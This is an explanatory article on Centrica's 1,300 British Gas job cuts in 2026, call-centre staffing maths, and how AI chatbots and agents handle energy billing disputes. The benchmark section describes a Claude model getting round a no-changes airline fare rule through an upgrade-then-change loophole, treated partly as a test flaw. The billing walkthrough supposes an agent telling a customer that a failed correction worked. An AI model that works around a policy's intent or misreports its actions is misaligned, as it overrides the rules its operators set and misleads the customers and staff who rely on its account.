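# Centrica's 1,300 British Gas job cuts and the role of AI

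## What Centrica announced and which jobs are going

On 23 July 2026 Centrica, the British energy company that owns British Gas, confirmed that it planned to cut about 1,300 jobs. British Gas, called Scottish Gas in Scotland, is the biggest supplier of gas to British households and also services boilers. Centrica also trades gas and power, owns stakes in nuclear stations and stores gas under the North Sea. Several news outlets described all the jobs being cut as call centre or customer service jobs at British Gas. The GMB, a trade union with members at the company, said British Gas was giving the work to chatbots. Chris O'Shea, Centrica's chief executive, attributed the cuts mainly to changes in how customers behave.

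Centrica had a monopoly on supplying gas to homes until 1998 and has competed for customers since. British Gas had 7.45 million domestic customers by the middle of 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *British Gas cuts 1,300 jobs as customers abandon call centres*, down from 7.5 million at the end of 2025. That drop of less than 1% is far smaller than the planned cut in the staff who deal with customers. Ofgem regulates this market, setting rules on how suppliers treat customers and limiting what they may charge households on default tariffs. In May 2026 British Gas agreed to pay £20 million in redress after Ofgem investigated its fitting of prepayment meters without customers' permission, according to Alliance News' *Centrica's British Gas owes GBP20 million in redress after Ofgem probe* (2026).

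### From 500 jobs in June to 1,300 in July

Centrica announced about 500 of the cuts in June 2026 and about 800 more on 23 July, when it published its half-year results. The company plans to make the cuts over two years, according to STV News' *British Gas owner Centrica plans overhaul with 1,300 job cuts*, the fullest account of the plan. The cuts are part of Centrica's transformation programme, which aims to save an underlying £500 million by 2030 through cost-cutting and technology. Centrica called the programme "technology-led" in its half-year report, and the Aberdeen and Grampian Chamber of Commerce repeated the phrase in its bulletin *Centrica cutting 1,300 jobs in tech-led transformation*.

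It is unclear whether the plan grew between June and July. AJ Bell's *Centrica half-year profit falls short and lowers Energy 2027 outlook* (2026), an agency report on an investment platform's website, describes the 1,300 as "800 more than initially planned", which would mean that it did. But Centrica may equally have settled on the whole number earlier and told one group of staff first. Centrica's results release (2026) doesn't settle the question, as it gives the cuts only one line: "c.1,300 proposed role reductions underway; c.14% reduction in customer operations workforce".

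A role reduction removes a job from the organisation, which can happen without a dismissal. The employer may make somebody redundant, leave a post empty when its holder resigns, or stop paying an outside contractor for the work. Centrica said it would use both redundancy and natural turnover, according to Eastern Eye, which gave no figures for either.

British law requires employers to consult before large-scale redundancies, so cuts of this kind remain proposals until the consultation ends. But Centrica had already completed some of the 1,300 job cuts by July, Job and Chourasia reported for Reuters in *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs*, though they did not report how many. Russell O'Brien, the finance chief, told investors that about £70 million of the programme's cost in the first half of 2026 was operating spending, and that probably a third of this went on redundancies and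 related efficiencies, according to the transcript published by Centrica (2026). A third is roughly £23 million. O'Brien did not link this money specifically to the 1,300 jobs, so it shows that people were leaving, or that Centrica was setting money aside for them to leave, but not whether their jobs were among the 1,300.

The 1,300 is also a gross figure. A Centrica spokesman told STV News that the company was recruiting more engineers and taking on 500 apprentices in 2026 (unrelated to June's 500 job cuts). O'Shea also expected to create more jobs supporting the company's digital platforms, Eastern Eye reported. If both plans hold, Centrica's headcount should fall by less than 1,300, though the new jobs would do little for telephone advisers unless they changed trade.

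### Which jobs make up the 1,300

Customer operations is the part of Centrica that answers customers' questions about bills, payments, meters and appointments. STV News reported cuts to "contact-based" jobs there, to offshore outsourced roles (jobs that another company's employees do for British Gas from abroad) and to group support functions. It did not list the support functions, but in most large companies the phrase covers finance, human resources, IT and similar departments that serve the whole business. Job and Chourasia reported the first two kinds of cut in nearly the same terms but did not mention cuts to support functions.

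| Kind of job | Number published | Employer | Part of the 14%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-based jobs in customer operations | About 500 | Centrica | Yes |
| Offshore outsourced roles | None | Contractors abroad | Probably |
| Group support functions | None | Centrica | Probably not |

Taking 500 from 1,300 leaves about 800 jobs, which must be a mix of offshore roles and support jobs if the list is complete. Neither Centrica's release nor the news reports break the 800 down further.

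This 800 is probably the 800 that Centrica added in July, and the 500 contact jobs are probably the 500 announced in June. *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs With the Spectre of AI*, a trade press report by CXM, reports that Centrica attributed the June cuts to fewer people calling in, which would explain cutting contact staff better than cutting accountants. But the only evidence for the match is this explanation and the equal round numbers, and at least one local newspaper seems to have read the July announcement differently. The Glasgow Evening Times headline of 23 July, listed on NewsNow's *Centrica news* page, was "Glasgow jobs at risk as British Gas to axe 800 roles". If the newspaper is right, some of the July cuts fall on customer service staff in Scotland, and the June figure must have included some jobs of another kind.

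The 14% allows a rough check. Five hundred is 14% of about 3,600, and 1,300 is 14% of about 9,300. STV News brought in the percentage after the customer operations and offshore cuts and before the support functions, which suggests that it measures the first two together. Call the number of offshore roles *x* and the size of the customer operations workforce, contractors included, *W*. Then

500 + *x* = 0.14 × *W*

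and a headcount for customer operations would be enough to split the 800. With a workforce of 6,000, for instance, *x* would be 340, and the support functions would lose the other 460. The 6,000 is only an illustration, since Centrica put no headcount in the release. The equation also stops working if Centrica left the contractors' staff out of its percentage. Then the 500 contact jobs make up the 14% by themselves, the workforce is about 3,600, and the percentage is no guide to the offshore roles at all.

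O'Brien's remarks to investors also bear on the question. In the presentation, he spoke of the 1,300 role reductions that Centrica had announced "across the Group", which fits a plan that reaches beyond British Gas's phone lines. Later, answering a question about the benefits of the transformation programme, he spoke of "1,300 colleagues leaving the group". That wording fits less well with a total that includes advisers employed by contractors abroad, because Centrica tends to use "colleague" for its own employees, as in the "colleague profit share" line in its results. If O'Brien meant the word strictly, the offshore roles come on top of the 1,300, and the support functions alone lose close to 800 jobs.

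That would mean more jobs going from Centrica's back offices than from its customer service teams. But one noun in a spoken answer is weak evidence, and Job and Chourasia counted the offshore positions among the 1,300. The best-supported reading is that the cuts cover about 500 of Centrica's own contact staff and about 800 other jobs, split in an unknown proportion between contractors abroad and support departments.

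### Were they 1,300 British Gas call centre jobs?

Three news reports seem to have treated two figures in Centrica's statement, the 1,300 job cuts and the 14% for customer operations, as the same fact. CXM's headline refers to "1,300 Contact Centre Jobs", and its report equates them with 14% of the customer operations workforce. Eastern Eye reports 1,300 customer service roles across British Gas and also gives the 14% figure. An agency report on AJ Bell's site places the cuts in the retail business, the division that includes British Gas, although O'Brien had placed them across the group. It also says the job cuts will lower operating costs by 3%, but O'Brien described a fall that had already happened.

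The mistake is easy to understand. The release mentions the job cuts just below a list of the retail division's achievements, including lower customer contact. In the presentation, O'Shea mentioned "fewer roles overall" while discussing the retail business, just after telling investors that contact per customer had fallen 20% in a year. Listeners could easily have concluded that the 1,300 people losing their jobs were call-centre staff, and that they were going because customers were calling less.

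The headline has some basis, because offshore staff also answer British Gas customers. If most of the 800 were offshore roles, the number of customer service jobs would be well above 500 and might come near 1,300, though many of them would be at other companies in other countries. If most were in the support departments, the number would be not much more than 500. In July, a careful headline could have said little more than "At least 500 customer service jobs at British Gas, and more at its contractors".

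The list of places needs the same care. Eastern Eye and CXM both reported that the cuts would affect customer service teams in six cities and towns:

- Glasgow and Edinburgh in Scotland
- Cardiff in Wales
- Leicester, Stockport and Leeds in England

According to a Wales Online headline on the NewsNow page, all 1,300 jobs are going "at six centres including one in Wales". This cannot be right if any of the jobs are offshore, and the support staff may not all work at the customer service sites either. The six centres are probably where the 500 or so contact staff work. Neither Eastern Eye nor CXM gave a figure for any one site, including Cardiff, or reported that a site would close.

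### The 200 jobs reported in November

Four months later, on 20 November 2026, Sky News reported that Centrica was cutting hundreds of jobs to save money. The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime) relayed the report in a short item, *Британская газовая компания Centrica уволит сотни сотрудников, сообщает Sky News* (2026), whose title means roughly "British gas company Centrica to lay off hundreds of employees, Sky News reports". According to the item, Centrica intends to cut about 200 jobs in a restructuring of its customer service division. ПРАЙМ did not report whether these jobs belong to telephone advisers, managers or back-office staff, or at which sites they are based.

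ПРАЙМ ends its item by noting that Centrica had already announced 1,300 cuts earlier in the year. It does not say whether the 200 cuts are additional, but that is the more natural reading, and it would bring the year's total to about 1,500. "Already" usually implies two separate rounds of cuts, and the transformation programme had years left to run. In July, O'Brien had told investors to expect spending on the programme to rise in the second half of 2026.

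The 200 job cuts may instead be part of the 1,300. Centrica was to make those cuts over two years, and in July many of them were still proposals. An employer carrying out such a plan has to tell staff in each department what will happen to their jobs. A customer service restructuring that removes 200 posts could well be one such step, even if it looked new to outsiders. ПРАЙМ quoted nobody from Centrica who might have clarified this. Until Centrica comments, 1,300 is the safer total, though 1,500 is fairly likely. If the 200 are extra, they increase customer service's share of the cuts and make the July headlines slightly more accurate.

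A week later, O'Shea said that the government would not take up a short-term arrangement to store gas at Rough over the winter, and that hundreds of jobs there could be at risk. Those jobs are separate from the 1,300 and depend on whether Britain wants to pay for gas storage. As many as 400 positions depend on the site directly or indirectly, according to EconoTimes' *Centrica Says Hundreds of Jobs at Rough Could Be at Risk* (2026), so some of them are presumably at other firms. Centrica had told investors in July that the store would be almost empty by winter and that the company did not intend to renew the site's production consent, which runs out in April 2027.

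## How fewer customer contacts turn into fewer jobs

The number of times an average Centrica customer gets in touch fell by 20% in the year to July 2026. Russell O'Brien told investors that this meant "less people that need to serve a customer", according to the transcript published by Centrica. A 20% fall in contact can remove the need for a fifth of the advisers, or for far fewer or far more, depending on how long the missing conversations used to take.

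### How a call centre works out its staffing

A planner first calculates the workload by multiplying the number of calls arriving per hour by the average handling time in hours. Handling time is the time an adviser spends on one contact, including work afterwards such as writing notes. Workload is measured in erlangs, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic.

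*A* = calls per hour × average handling time in hours

An imaginary call centre gets 600 calls an hour, each needing 10 minutes, or a sixth of an hour. These figures do not come from Centrica. The workload is 100 erlangs, which means that on average 100 advisers are busy at any moment.

Employing exactly 100 advisers would still leave callers in a long queue, because calls arrive unevenly. Six people might ring in one minute and fourteen in the next, and an adviser can't save up the idle time from a quiet minute to use in a busy one. Planners therefore add a margin:

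*N* = *A* + *β*√*A*

Here *N* is the number of advisers on duty, and the company chooses *β* according to how fast it wants to answer calls. With *β* = 1, the imaginary call centre needs 100 + 10 = 110 advisers. The square root appears because the number of calls in progress typically varies at random by about √*A*, so a workload of 100 tends to vary by about 10 either way. With the same *β*, a call centre with four times the workload needs only twice as many extra advisers.

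This rule is a shortcut for a model called Erlang C, the best-known and simplest queueing model for call centres according to *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018), a thesis on contact centres. The model assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that there is only one type of call, that all advisers are interchangeable and that no caller ever hangs up. It also assumes a particular spread of call lengths, with many short calls and a few very long ones. The chance that a caller has to wait is then

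P(wait) = *T* ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *T*), where *T* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

The terms before the last *T* in the brackets are the relative likelihoods of finding no calls in progress, one call, two calls and so on up to *N* − 1. *T* is the combined relative likelihood of every case in which all the advisers are busy. The average wait across all callers is P(wait) times the average handling time, divided by *N* − *A*.

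Cutting the number of advisers from 110 to 101 raises the share of callers who wait from about 24% to 88%, and the average wait from 14 seconds to nearly nine minutes. A company that underestimates its workload by a few per cent will therefore soon get complaints from customers.

*The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), a paper on services whose customers come back, reports that the shortcut closely matches the full model even for small teams. Large teams also spend less of their time idle. In the terms of *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), the idle share of advisers' time is roughly *β* divided by the square root of the team's size. The 110 advisers are busy 91% of the time, while a team of 13 with a workload of 10 erlangs would be busy only 77% of the time. A call centre loses a little of this advantage as it shrinks. If calls fall by 20%, to 480 an hour, the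 workload falls to 80 erlangs and the rule gives 89 advisers, a cut of 19%.

Real call volumes vary more than Erlang C allows for, since a cold snap or a price rise can change the average itself. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) fits several models that account for this and shows that they require more staff. The most cautious model adds a margin of extra staff proportional to the workload instead of to its square root. Under that rule, a 20% fall in calls reduces staff by exactly 20%, so the choice of model affects the size of the team much more than the percentage cut.

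A company can also pay an outsourcer to take the overflow. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) combines the square-root rule with a threshold beyond which calls go to the outside firm. If British Gas used its offshore contractors this way, they would be the first to lose work when calls fell, which would fit the cuts to offshore roles. But the contractors may equally have handled whole categories of work alone.

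The rule gives the number of advisers on duty at one time, but the company has to employ many more. Suppose advisers work a 37.5-hour week and spend 30% of it on breaks, leave, sickness and training, which leaves about 26 hours for customers. If the lines are open for 60 hours a week and equally busy throughout, 110 advisers on duty require about 251 employees, and 89 require about 203. The cut is still 19% if the share of lost time stays at 30%, but it is smaller if the remaining calls require more training.

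### Which calls disappear

So far we have assumed that the average call stays at 10 minutes, but it would probably get longer if contacts fell because of self-service, meaning customers completing tasks without a member of staff. Customers can easily submit a meter reading, check a balance or move a payment date in an app, and those calls would have been short. Someone whose bill is based on a neighbour's meter, or who is closing the account of a parent who has died, is more likely to need to speak to a person, and to need a longer call.

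In each of the last three rows of the table, the call centre has lost the same 120 calls an hour.

| What happens | Calls per hour | Average handling time | Workload (erlangs) | Advisers on duty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 10 minutes | 100 | 110 | – |
| Typical calls disappear | 480 | 10 minutes | 80 | 89 | −19% |
| Short calls disappear | 480 | 11.5 minutes | 92 | 102 | −7% |
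| Long calls disappear | 480 | 7.5 minutes | 60 | 68 | −38% |

In the third row, the calls that disappeared lasted 4 minutes each. They were a fifth of the calls but only 8% of the work, so the average length of the remaining calls rises to 11.5 minutes. If it rose to 12.5 minutes, the workload would be back at 100 erlangs, and the company couldn't cut any jobs without making customers wait longer.

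Call lengths probably differ enough for this to happen. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* cites earlier research on call centres in which the standard deviation of service times was about as large as the mean. If the average call lasts 10 minutes, that implies many calls of two or three minutes and some of half an hour or more.

It is harder to tell whether this has happened at British Gas, because neither O'Shea nor O'Brien gave a handling time when they presented the 20% fall to investors. Even a before-and-after average would be ambiguous, because software that writes up an adviser's notes can shorten calls while self-service removes the easy ones. It would be more useful to know the number of enquiries of each type and how long each type took to handle.

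### Removing the reason to call

The last row of the table describes a company that has got rid of its long calls, which averaged 20 minutes. A company can do this by preventing the problems that cause them. A wrong bill is the standard example. The customer calls to query it, an adviser checks the meter readings and issues a correction, and the customer may call again if the correction doesn't arrive or the direct debit is still too high. Getting the bill right prevents these calls and the back-office work between them. This requires accurate meter data and a sound billing system rather than a chatbot.

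O'Shea told investors that Centrica had to "get it right first time" and give customers less reason to get in touch. In its half-year report, Centrica likewise promised to "address the root causes of customer contact", in a passage quoted by the AGCC, though it added that AI tools would support the work. AI could help without talking to customers, for instance by flagging an implausible bill before it goes out.

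An energy supplier's mistakes create work for its advisers, but that work is hardly secure. Npower had trouble with its billing system and in December 2015 was ordered to pay £26 million to customers over inaccurate bills and mishandled complaints, according to Eurofound's *Npower, Internal restructuring in United Kingdom* (2016), a factsheet from the EU agency that studies working life. Npower dropped from second to sixth among British energy suppliers and was restructuring by March 2016. It had already closed several offices in 2014 and moved some customer service work to contractors or to India.

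There is only indirect evidence that Centrica is making fewer mistakes. Centrica (2026) reports that complaints per customer and inbound contact were both lower across its retail business in the first half of 2026. Fewer billing errors could explain both, but so could faster answers or a better app. The much warmer than normal weather may also have contributed, because people who use less heating have smaller bills to question.

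### What fell by 20%

O'Brien and O'Shea both told investors that contact *per customer* had fallen by 20%. Speaking to reporters on the same day, O'Shea referred to "a 20 per cent reduction in customer calls", as the AGCC reported. These are different measures. Contact can include emails, web chats and messages as well as calls, and a figure per customer leaves out changes in the number of customers. Staffing depends on the total:

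total contact = number of customers × contact per customer

Changes in customer numbers make little difference to the fall in total contact, which is close to a fifth. Contact per customer fell 20%, and British Gas lost about 0.7% of its household customers in the first half of 2026. Together, those would reduce total contact by about 20.5%. The year-on-year comparison also reaches back into 2025, when Centrica's household customers in the UK and Ireland rose by 1% to 7.96 million, according to the Oman Observer's *British Gas profits tumble as household supply arm sees £80m hit* (2026). With a 1% rise instead, total contact would fall by about 19%.

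The difference between calls and contact could matter more. If 12 out of 60 callers switch to web chat, calls fall by 20% but total contact stays the same, and a person or system still has to answer those 12 chats. If calls and total contact both fell by 20% at British Gas, contact through other channels must also have fallen by about 20%. That would mean customers were getting in touch less, or were using self-service that Centrica doesn't count as contact, rather than just switching from phone to chat. But the simpler explanation for the two identical figures is that O'Shea was giving reporters the same statistic in everyday words.

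Centrica also reported that about 90% of customers use digital channels. O'Shea told reporters that they do so "in the first instance", so the 90% includes customers who try the app, get stuck and then phone an adviser. The share who phone could therefore be higher than 10%. Without the previous year's figure, the 90% also can't explain a fall in contacts, because it doesn't show whether digital use has grown.

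### How large a workforce the 14% implies

If the 14% cut in customer operations covers only the 500 or so contact-based jobs, it implies a workforce of about 3,600. If it covers all 1,300 jobs, as AJ Bell reported, it implies about 9,300. Rounding alone makes both estimates uncertain by a few per cent.

The higher figure seems too high for a company of Centrica's size. Centrica (2023) reported a direct headcount of 20,590 for the whole group at 30 June 2023, down from 25,835 in 2020 (Centrica, 2020). A customer operations workforce of 9,300 would be 45% of the 2023 total, compared with 17% for a workforce of 3,600, and the group also employs boiler engineers, energy traders and gas site staff. The 2023 headcount is three years old, but it would have to have changed a great deal to make 9,300 plausible.

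If the 14% includes the offshore roles, as the STV News report suggests, the workforce is between the two figures. Contractors could make up some of the difference, since a direct headcount leaves them out. Eurofound reports that 11,500 people worked for Npower before its 2016 restructuring, but only 7,500 were its own employees.

The number of contacts that advisers can handle provides another check on the size of the workforce. An adviser who is available to customers for 26 hours a week, is busy 91% of that time and takes 10 minutes per contact can handle about 7,400 contacts a year. At that rate, 3,600 advisers could handle about 27 million contacts, or 2.6 for each of the 10.2 million customers Centrica reported in 2023, including small businesses and Irish households. A workforce of 9,300 could handle nearly seven per customer, which seems a lot for a company that most people contact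 only when something is wrong. Both results are too high because some staff will be managers or people who correct bills and never take calls, but the lower workforce still looks more realistic.

A modest shift towards harder calls would be enough to explain why a 20% fall in contact led to a cut of only 14%. In the imaginary call centre, a 14% cut would be right if the average handling time had risen from 10 minutes to about 10.7. Centrica may also be keeping some staff in reserve in case contact picks up again, although STV News reported that the company regards the change in customers' behaviour as structural.

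Some of the work, such as debt collection, may also be growing. Centrica's charge for unpaid bills in its UK energy supply business rose from £159 million in the first half of 2025 to £216 million a year later, and O'Brien told investors that staff had "redoubled their efforts" to collect the money. Chasing debts takes staff time, but a count of customers who get in touch doesn't include that work.

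The cuts may also go beyond 14%. If the roughly 200 customer service jobs that ПРАЙМ reported in November are additional to the first 500, and the workforce was 3,600, the total cut is a little over 19%. The staffing rule gives almost exactly the same cut for a 20% fall in calls of unchanged length. The match may well be a coincidence, since it holds only if the November cuts are new and the 14% excludes contractors, and Centrica has confirmed neither.

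## What AI does when a customer contacts an energy supplier

In its half-year report, Centrica promised a "targeted deployment of artificial intelligence tools" to support its work on the causes of customer contact, AGCC reported. That could mean software that sorts complaints by cause, which customers never see, or a system that talks to customers and then changes their bills. Only the second could handle a whole enquiry without an adviser.

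A customer whose electricity usually costs about £60 a month might receive a bill for £250 because the supplier had no meter reading that month and overestimated her usage. Software could help her in four different ways.

| Tool | What happens with the disputed bill |
|---|---|
| Self-service in an app | The customer types in a meter reading, and ordinary billing software recalculates the bill |
| Scripted chatbot | The customer picks "my bill is too high" from a menu, or types words that the software matches to it, and gets a prepared answer |
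| AI agent | A system built on a language model discusses the bill in ordinary language, looks up the account and issues a correction |
| Agent-assist tool | A human adviser talks to the customer while software suggests answers or writes up the notes |

These categories overlap. Programmers can connect a scripted chatbot to the billing system, and a company can put a language model in a chat window without letting it change accounts. A customer can't reliably tell which kind she is using. The app matters most at British Gas, though it may involve no AI at all. O'Shea told investors that most customers now serve themselves, mainly through the app, according to the transcript published by Centrica.

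### A disputed bill, step by step

Suppose the customer's last real meter reading was 41,300 kilowatt-hours. The supplier estimated the new one at 42,300, but her meter shows 41,550. At 25p per kilowatt-hour, excluding the standing charge, she owes £62.50 for 250 kilowatt-hours rather than £250 for 1,000.

An AI agent handles a customer's query in a loop. The language model processes the conversation so far and produces either a reply to the customer or a request to another program, such as one for the account's meter readings. The program returns the readings, which are added to the model's input, and the loop starts again. The consultancy Baringa (2026) counts ten layers in every AI agent and describes speech, language models and voice synthesis as largely commoditised. It advises buyers to look harder at orchestration, which coordinates the components, and observability, which lets staff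 see what the agent did.

The agent first has to identify the customer, perhaps from a name, a postcode and a code sent to her phone. If the checks are too loose, it may show her account to somebody else, and the supplier may only find out when she complains. If they are too strict, they shut out people who have just moved house or are contacting the supplier for an elderly parent. These people abandon the chat and often phone instead.

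Next, the agent has to work out what she wants. "Why is my bill so high?" may be about a wrong reading, a price rise or a cold month, or it may mean that she can't pay. If the agent assumes too early that she can't pay, it may offer her a payment plan for £187.50 that she doesn't owe. Typical signs of a misunderstanding are that the customer keeps rephrasing her question and that the chat passes through several teams.

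The agent then needs the account data and the supplier's policy. Ofgem's rules generally stop suppliers from charging households for energy used more than 12 months ago if the supplier failed to bill for it at the time. An agent working from an outdated policy document might still demand the money. A language model can also make up a plausible rule when it finds none. These mistakes are hard to spot in a transcript because wrong answers read as well as right ones, so the supplier has to check answers against its policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

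The agent then has to choose an action, such as asking for a photograph of the meter, accepting the reading and issuing a new bill, reducing the direct debit, or sending an engineer. A £20 goodwill credit might end the chat fastest, but the bill would still be wrong. The customer can make mistakes too. If she types 45,150 instead of 41,550, an agent that accepts any number would produce a bill for £962.50. Suppliers can guard against this with fixed limits in ordinary software that the model can't override, such as a maximum refund. OpenAI sells a platform called Presence on which companies run voice and chat agents. CXM reported that Presence gives each agent a single job, limits its access to the systems relevant to that job, and tests it on simulated awkward cases before it goes live.

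To carry out the action, the agent has to write to the billing system, and this step can fail in less obvious ways. If the system is slow to respond, the agent may try again and credit the £187.50 twice. Or the change may fail while the agent tells the customer it worked. Duplicate credits should turn up in the accounts, but a failed correction may go unnoticed until the next bill.

The agent should fetch the new bill and confirm that it comes to £62.50. It should also look for side effects, such as a direct debit that rose because of the high bill and may not fall when the bill is corrected. If it stayed high, the customer would contact the supplier again some weeks later, and the supplier might record this as a new, unrelated enquiry.

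The AI agent can hand the customer over to a human adviser at any of these points. The customer may ask for a person, the identity check may fail, or the refund may exceed the agent's limit. The adviser then needs the transcript, so that the customer doesn't have to start again, and a list of any changes the agent has already made, so that the adviser doesn't issue the same credit twice. An agent that hands over at the first difficulty saves little work, but waiting too long wastes the customer's time and leaves the adviser with an angrier caller.

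Small error rates add up over a sequence like this. If each of the seven steps went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 87% of enquiries would go right from start to finish (0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87). Good checking raises that figure because it catches some earlier mistakes.

### What British Gas is known to use

British Gas's chatbot is called Cosmo. Tech Leaders Intel's *The Value of Forgettable Customer Experiences*, a podcast episode with Centrica's Adam Waite, introduces it as a "customer-facing authenticating chatbot" that won a customer service award in 2023. Authenticating means checking who the customer is, which is the first step in handling the disputed bill. Decision Marketing's *British Gas books in CTI Digital for AI chatbot project* describes Cosmo as a live chat widget and reports that an agency tested it on users with eye-tracking and screen capture. The tests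 were meant to guide "future AI chatbot initiatives", which suggests that British Gas did not yet consider Cosmo the AI chatbot it wanted.

Cisco's *How Webex Connect enables seamless customer experience across digital channels* (2025) gives the fullest account of what Cosmo does, though Cisco sells the software around it. As of July 2025, the automated phone menu offers callers the option to move to WhatsApp or text message. If a caller accepts, an automated exchange collects details such as name and postcode, and Cisco's Webex software sends the caller to the right team. The adviser sees those details and any earlier conversation before replying. If the customer returns to WhatsApp later, Cosmo checks their identity and routes them.

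Cisco lists billing disputes among the enquiries the system covers, along with payments, tariff switches and home moves. But it does not describe Cosmo correcting a bill, and it lists better "conversational automation and self-serve capabilities" among Centrica's future plans. So a British Gas customer with a £250 bill may well have given her details to an automated system and had a human adviser sort out the bill.

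According to Cisco, 13,780 customers chose WhatsApp in the first week, and 5% of customers were moving to it by the time of the case study. These figures measure how many customers changed channel, not how many enquiries software resolved. Moving to chat can still save work, because an adviser can handle several written conversations at once but only one phone call. Cisco also reports that 1,300 human advisers were serving customers through digital channels. It is a coincidence that this number matches the job cuts announced a year later.

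Cisco gives WhatsApp customer ratings for two teams, and both were good, with net promoter scores as high as +60 for one and +40 for the other. The net promoter score is the percentage of customers who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not recommend it. Neither team handles billing disputes, and the customers who gave ratings had chosen to use WhatsApp, so the scores can't show that it works better than the phone.

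British Gas also uses software from CallMiner to assess its human advisers. Analysts used to check a few of each adviser's conversations each month, but the software now scores phone calls and web chats automatically, according to CallMiner's *British Gas Scales Quality & Regulatory Assurance from Thousands to Millions*. The software checks whether advisers say the right things and, using data from other systems, whether they take the right actions on the account. Advisers can challenge their scores. CallMiner describes British Gas as a "20-million-contact operation", apparently per year.

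Before the launch, British Gas required the automated scores to agree with human reviewers at least 80% of the time. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because if reviewers passed 80% of calls on some criterion, software that passed every call would also agree with them 80% of the time. CallMiner does not report how often reviewers failed a call, or how many of those failures the software caught. It says quality scores have since risen by about 10%, and credits coaching based on the software's output for the rise in regulatory scores. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the rise the coaching caused.

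A third use of AI, finding the root causes of complaints, matches Centrica's half-year wording most closely. The analytics team at British Gas Services and Solutions used AI for this, according to DataIQ, which wrote up the project for its 2024 awards. CallMiner quotes a British Gas manager whose job title is "Operational Root Cause Manager". The "targeted" tools may therefore be mostly for finding root causes, though Centrica could also be extending Cosmo.

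Some of the improvement in service has nothing to do with AI. Centrica's *Business review* reports that complaints per UK household energy customer fell from 10.1% to 8.1% in 2025, and it links higher customer satisfaction to finishing the move of household accounts to a new platform, Ignition. British Gas still does badly on bills compared with its rivals. Citizens Advice's *British Gas customer service* gives it 2.0 out of 5 for billing and metering and 1.0 for complaints in April to June 2026, but 4.2 for waiting times. Its customers seem to have more reason than most to contact their supplier, though they can get through fairly quickly.

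### What Centrica has not disclosed

Centrica's public statements about AI are much vaguer than its suppliers' case studies. In Centrica's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025*, O'Shea wrote that the company had been "using technology and AI" to make things simpler for customers, and listed reduced call volumes among the results. He named no product and did not separate AI from other technology. The January 2026 announcement of a four-year deal with Vodafone Business was no more specific. According to *Vodafone Business & Centrica partner to power digital transformation* (Hill, 2026), it promised that generative AI and machine learning would deliver personalised experiences for customers and employees.

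O'Brien told investors that technology probably accounted for another third of the transformation programme's operating spending in the first half of 2026, about as much as redundancies and related efficiencies. He didn't say how much of the technology spending was for customer service.

The Cisco and CallMiner case studies and the half-year summary on Centrica's website don't report what share of enquiries Cosmo completes without a person, how often it hands customers over or how often it makes mistakes. Cisco doesn't identify the technology behind Cosmo, so it may or may not run on a language model. Neither case study mentions software that suggests replies to British Gas advisers during a conversation.

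CXM reported that over nine in ten enquiries now go through the app, website, chatbot or WhatsApp instead of by phone, but O'Shea's figure was for customers who try a digital channel first. It is not an automation rate, partly because customers who use WhatsApp may be writing to a human adviser.

### How AI agents score on customer service tests

Without results from British Gas, the best guide to what current AI agents can do is a family of tests that began with *τ-bench* (tau-bench), which Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn, Pedram Razavi and Karthik Narasimhan published in 2024. Each task gives the agent a written policy and access to the database of an imaginary online shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, such as to return one item and exchange another.

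Scoring is all or nothing. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. In a version for energy, the database should show a reading of 41,550 and a bill for £62.50 for our customer, with nothing else changed. An agent that explained the bill politely and accurately but then credited the customer twice would score zero.

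The researchers also ran each task several times, because a language model can handle the same request differently on different attempts. Their measure, written pass^*k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* trials from *n*. An agent with six successes in eight trials gets 75% for a single attempt, but only 15 ÷ 70, or 21%, for four attempts in a row. The benchmark averages these estimates over all the tasks.

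Repeated trials show whether an agent fails at particular kinds of enquiry or unpredictably across all of them. If four kinds of enquiry are equally common, an agent with a 75% chance of success at each kind lets down a quarter of customers, and so does one that always handles three kinds correctly and always fails at the fourth. But the first agent has a pass^4 (the share of enquiries handled correctly in all four trials) of 32%, and the second has 75%. A supplier using the second agent can identify the enquiries it gets wrong and send them straight to people, whereas the first may fail at a disputed bill that it handled correctly in an earlier test.

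Scores have risen fast since the original study, in which GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% in the shop. A 2025 successor, *τ²-bench*, added a telecoms company whose customers have to do some steps themselves, such as changing a phone setting, much as an energy customer has to read the meter. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 99.3% of the telecoms tasks and 91.9% of the shop tasks. These are average success rates, so they don't show how often the model would succeed eight times in a row.

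Part of the remaining gap may come from the tests themselves. In a 2025 test, an earlier Claude model dealt with an airline customer whose cheap ticket didn't allow changes. The policy did allow upgrades, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

AI agents still struggled to find the right policy in early 2026. *τ-Knowledge*, a test from March 2026, requires agents at a fictional bank to search about 700 linked documents and then update accounts. The best models completed only about a quarter of its tasks. That result is probably out of date, because newer models have come out since and scores on earlier tests rose quickly. But the test resembles an energy supplier's work more closely than one set in a shop with a single short policy. The databases in these tests are also normally reliable,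 whereas a real supplier's records can be wrong, for example when two neighbours' meters are swapped.

### What happened in real customer service

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 support workers who answered technical questions by chat at a large software company. An agent-assist tool suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. The company gave workers the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

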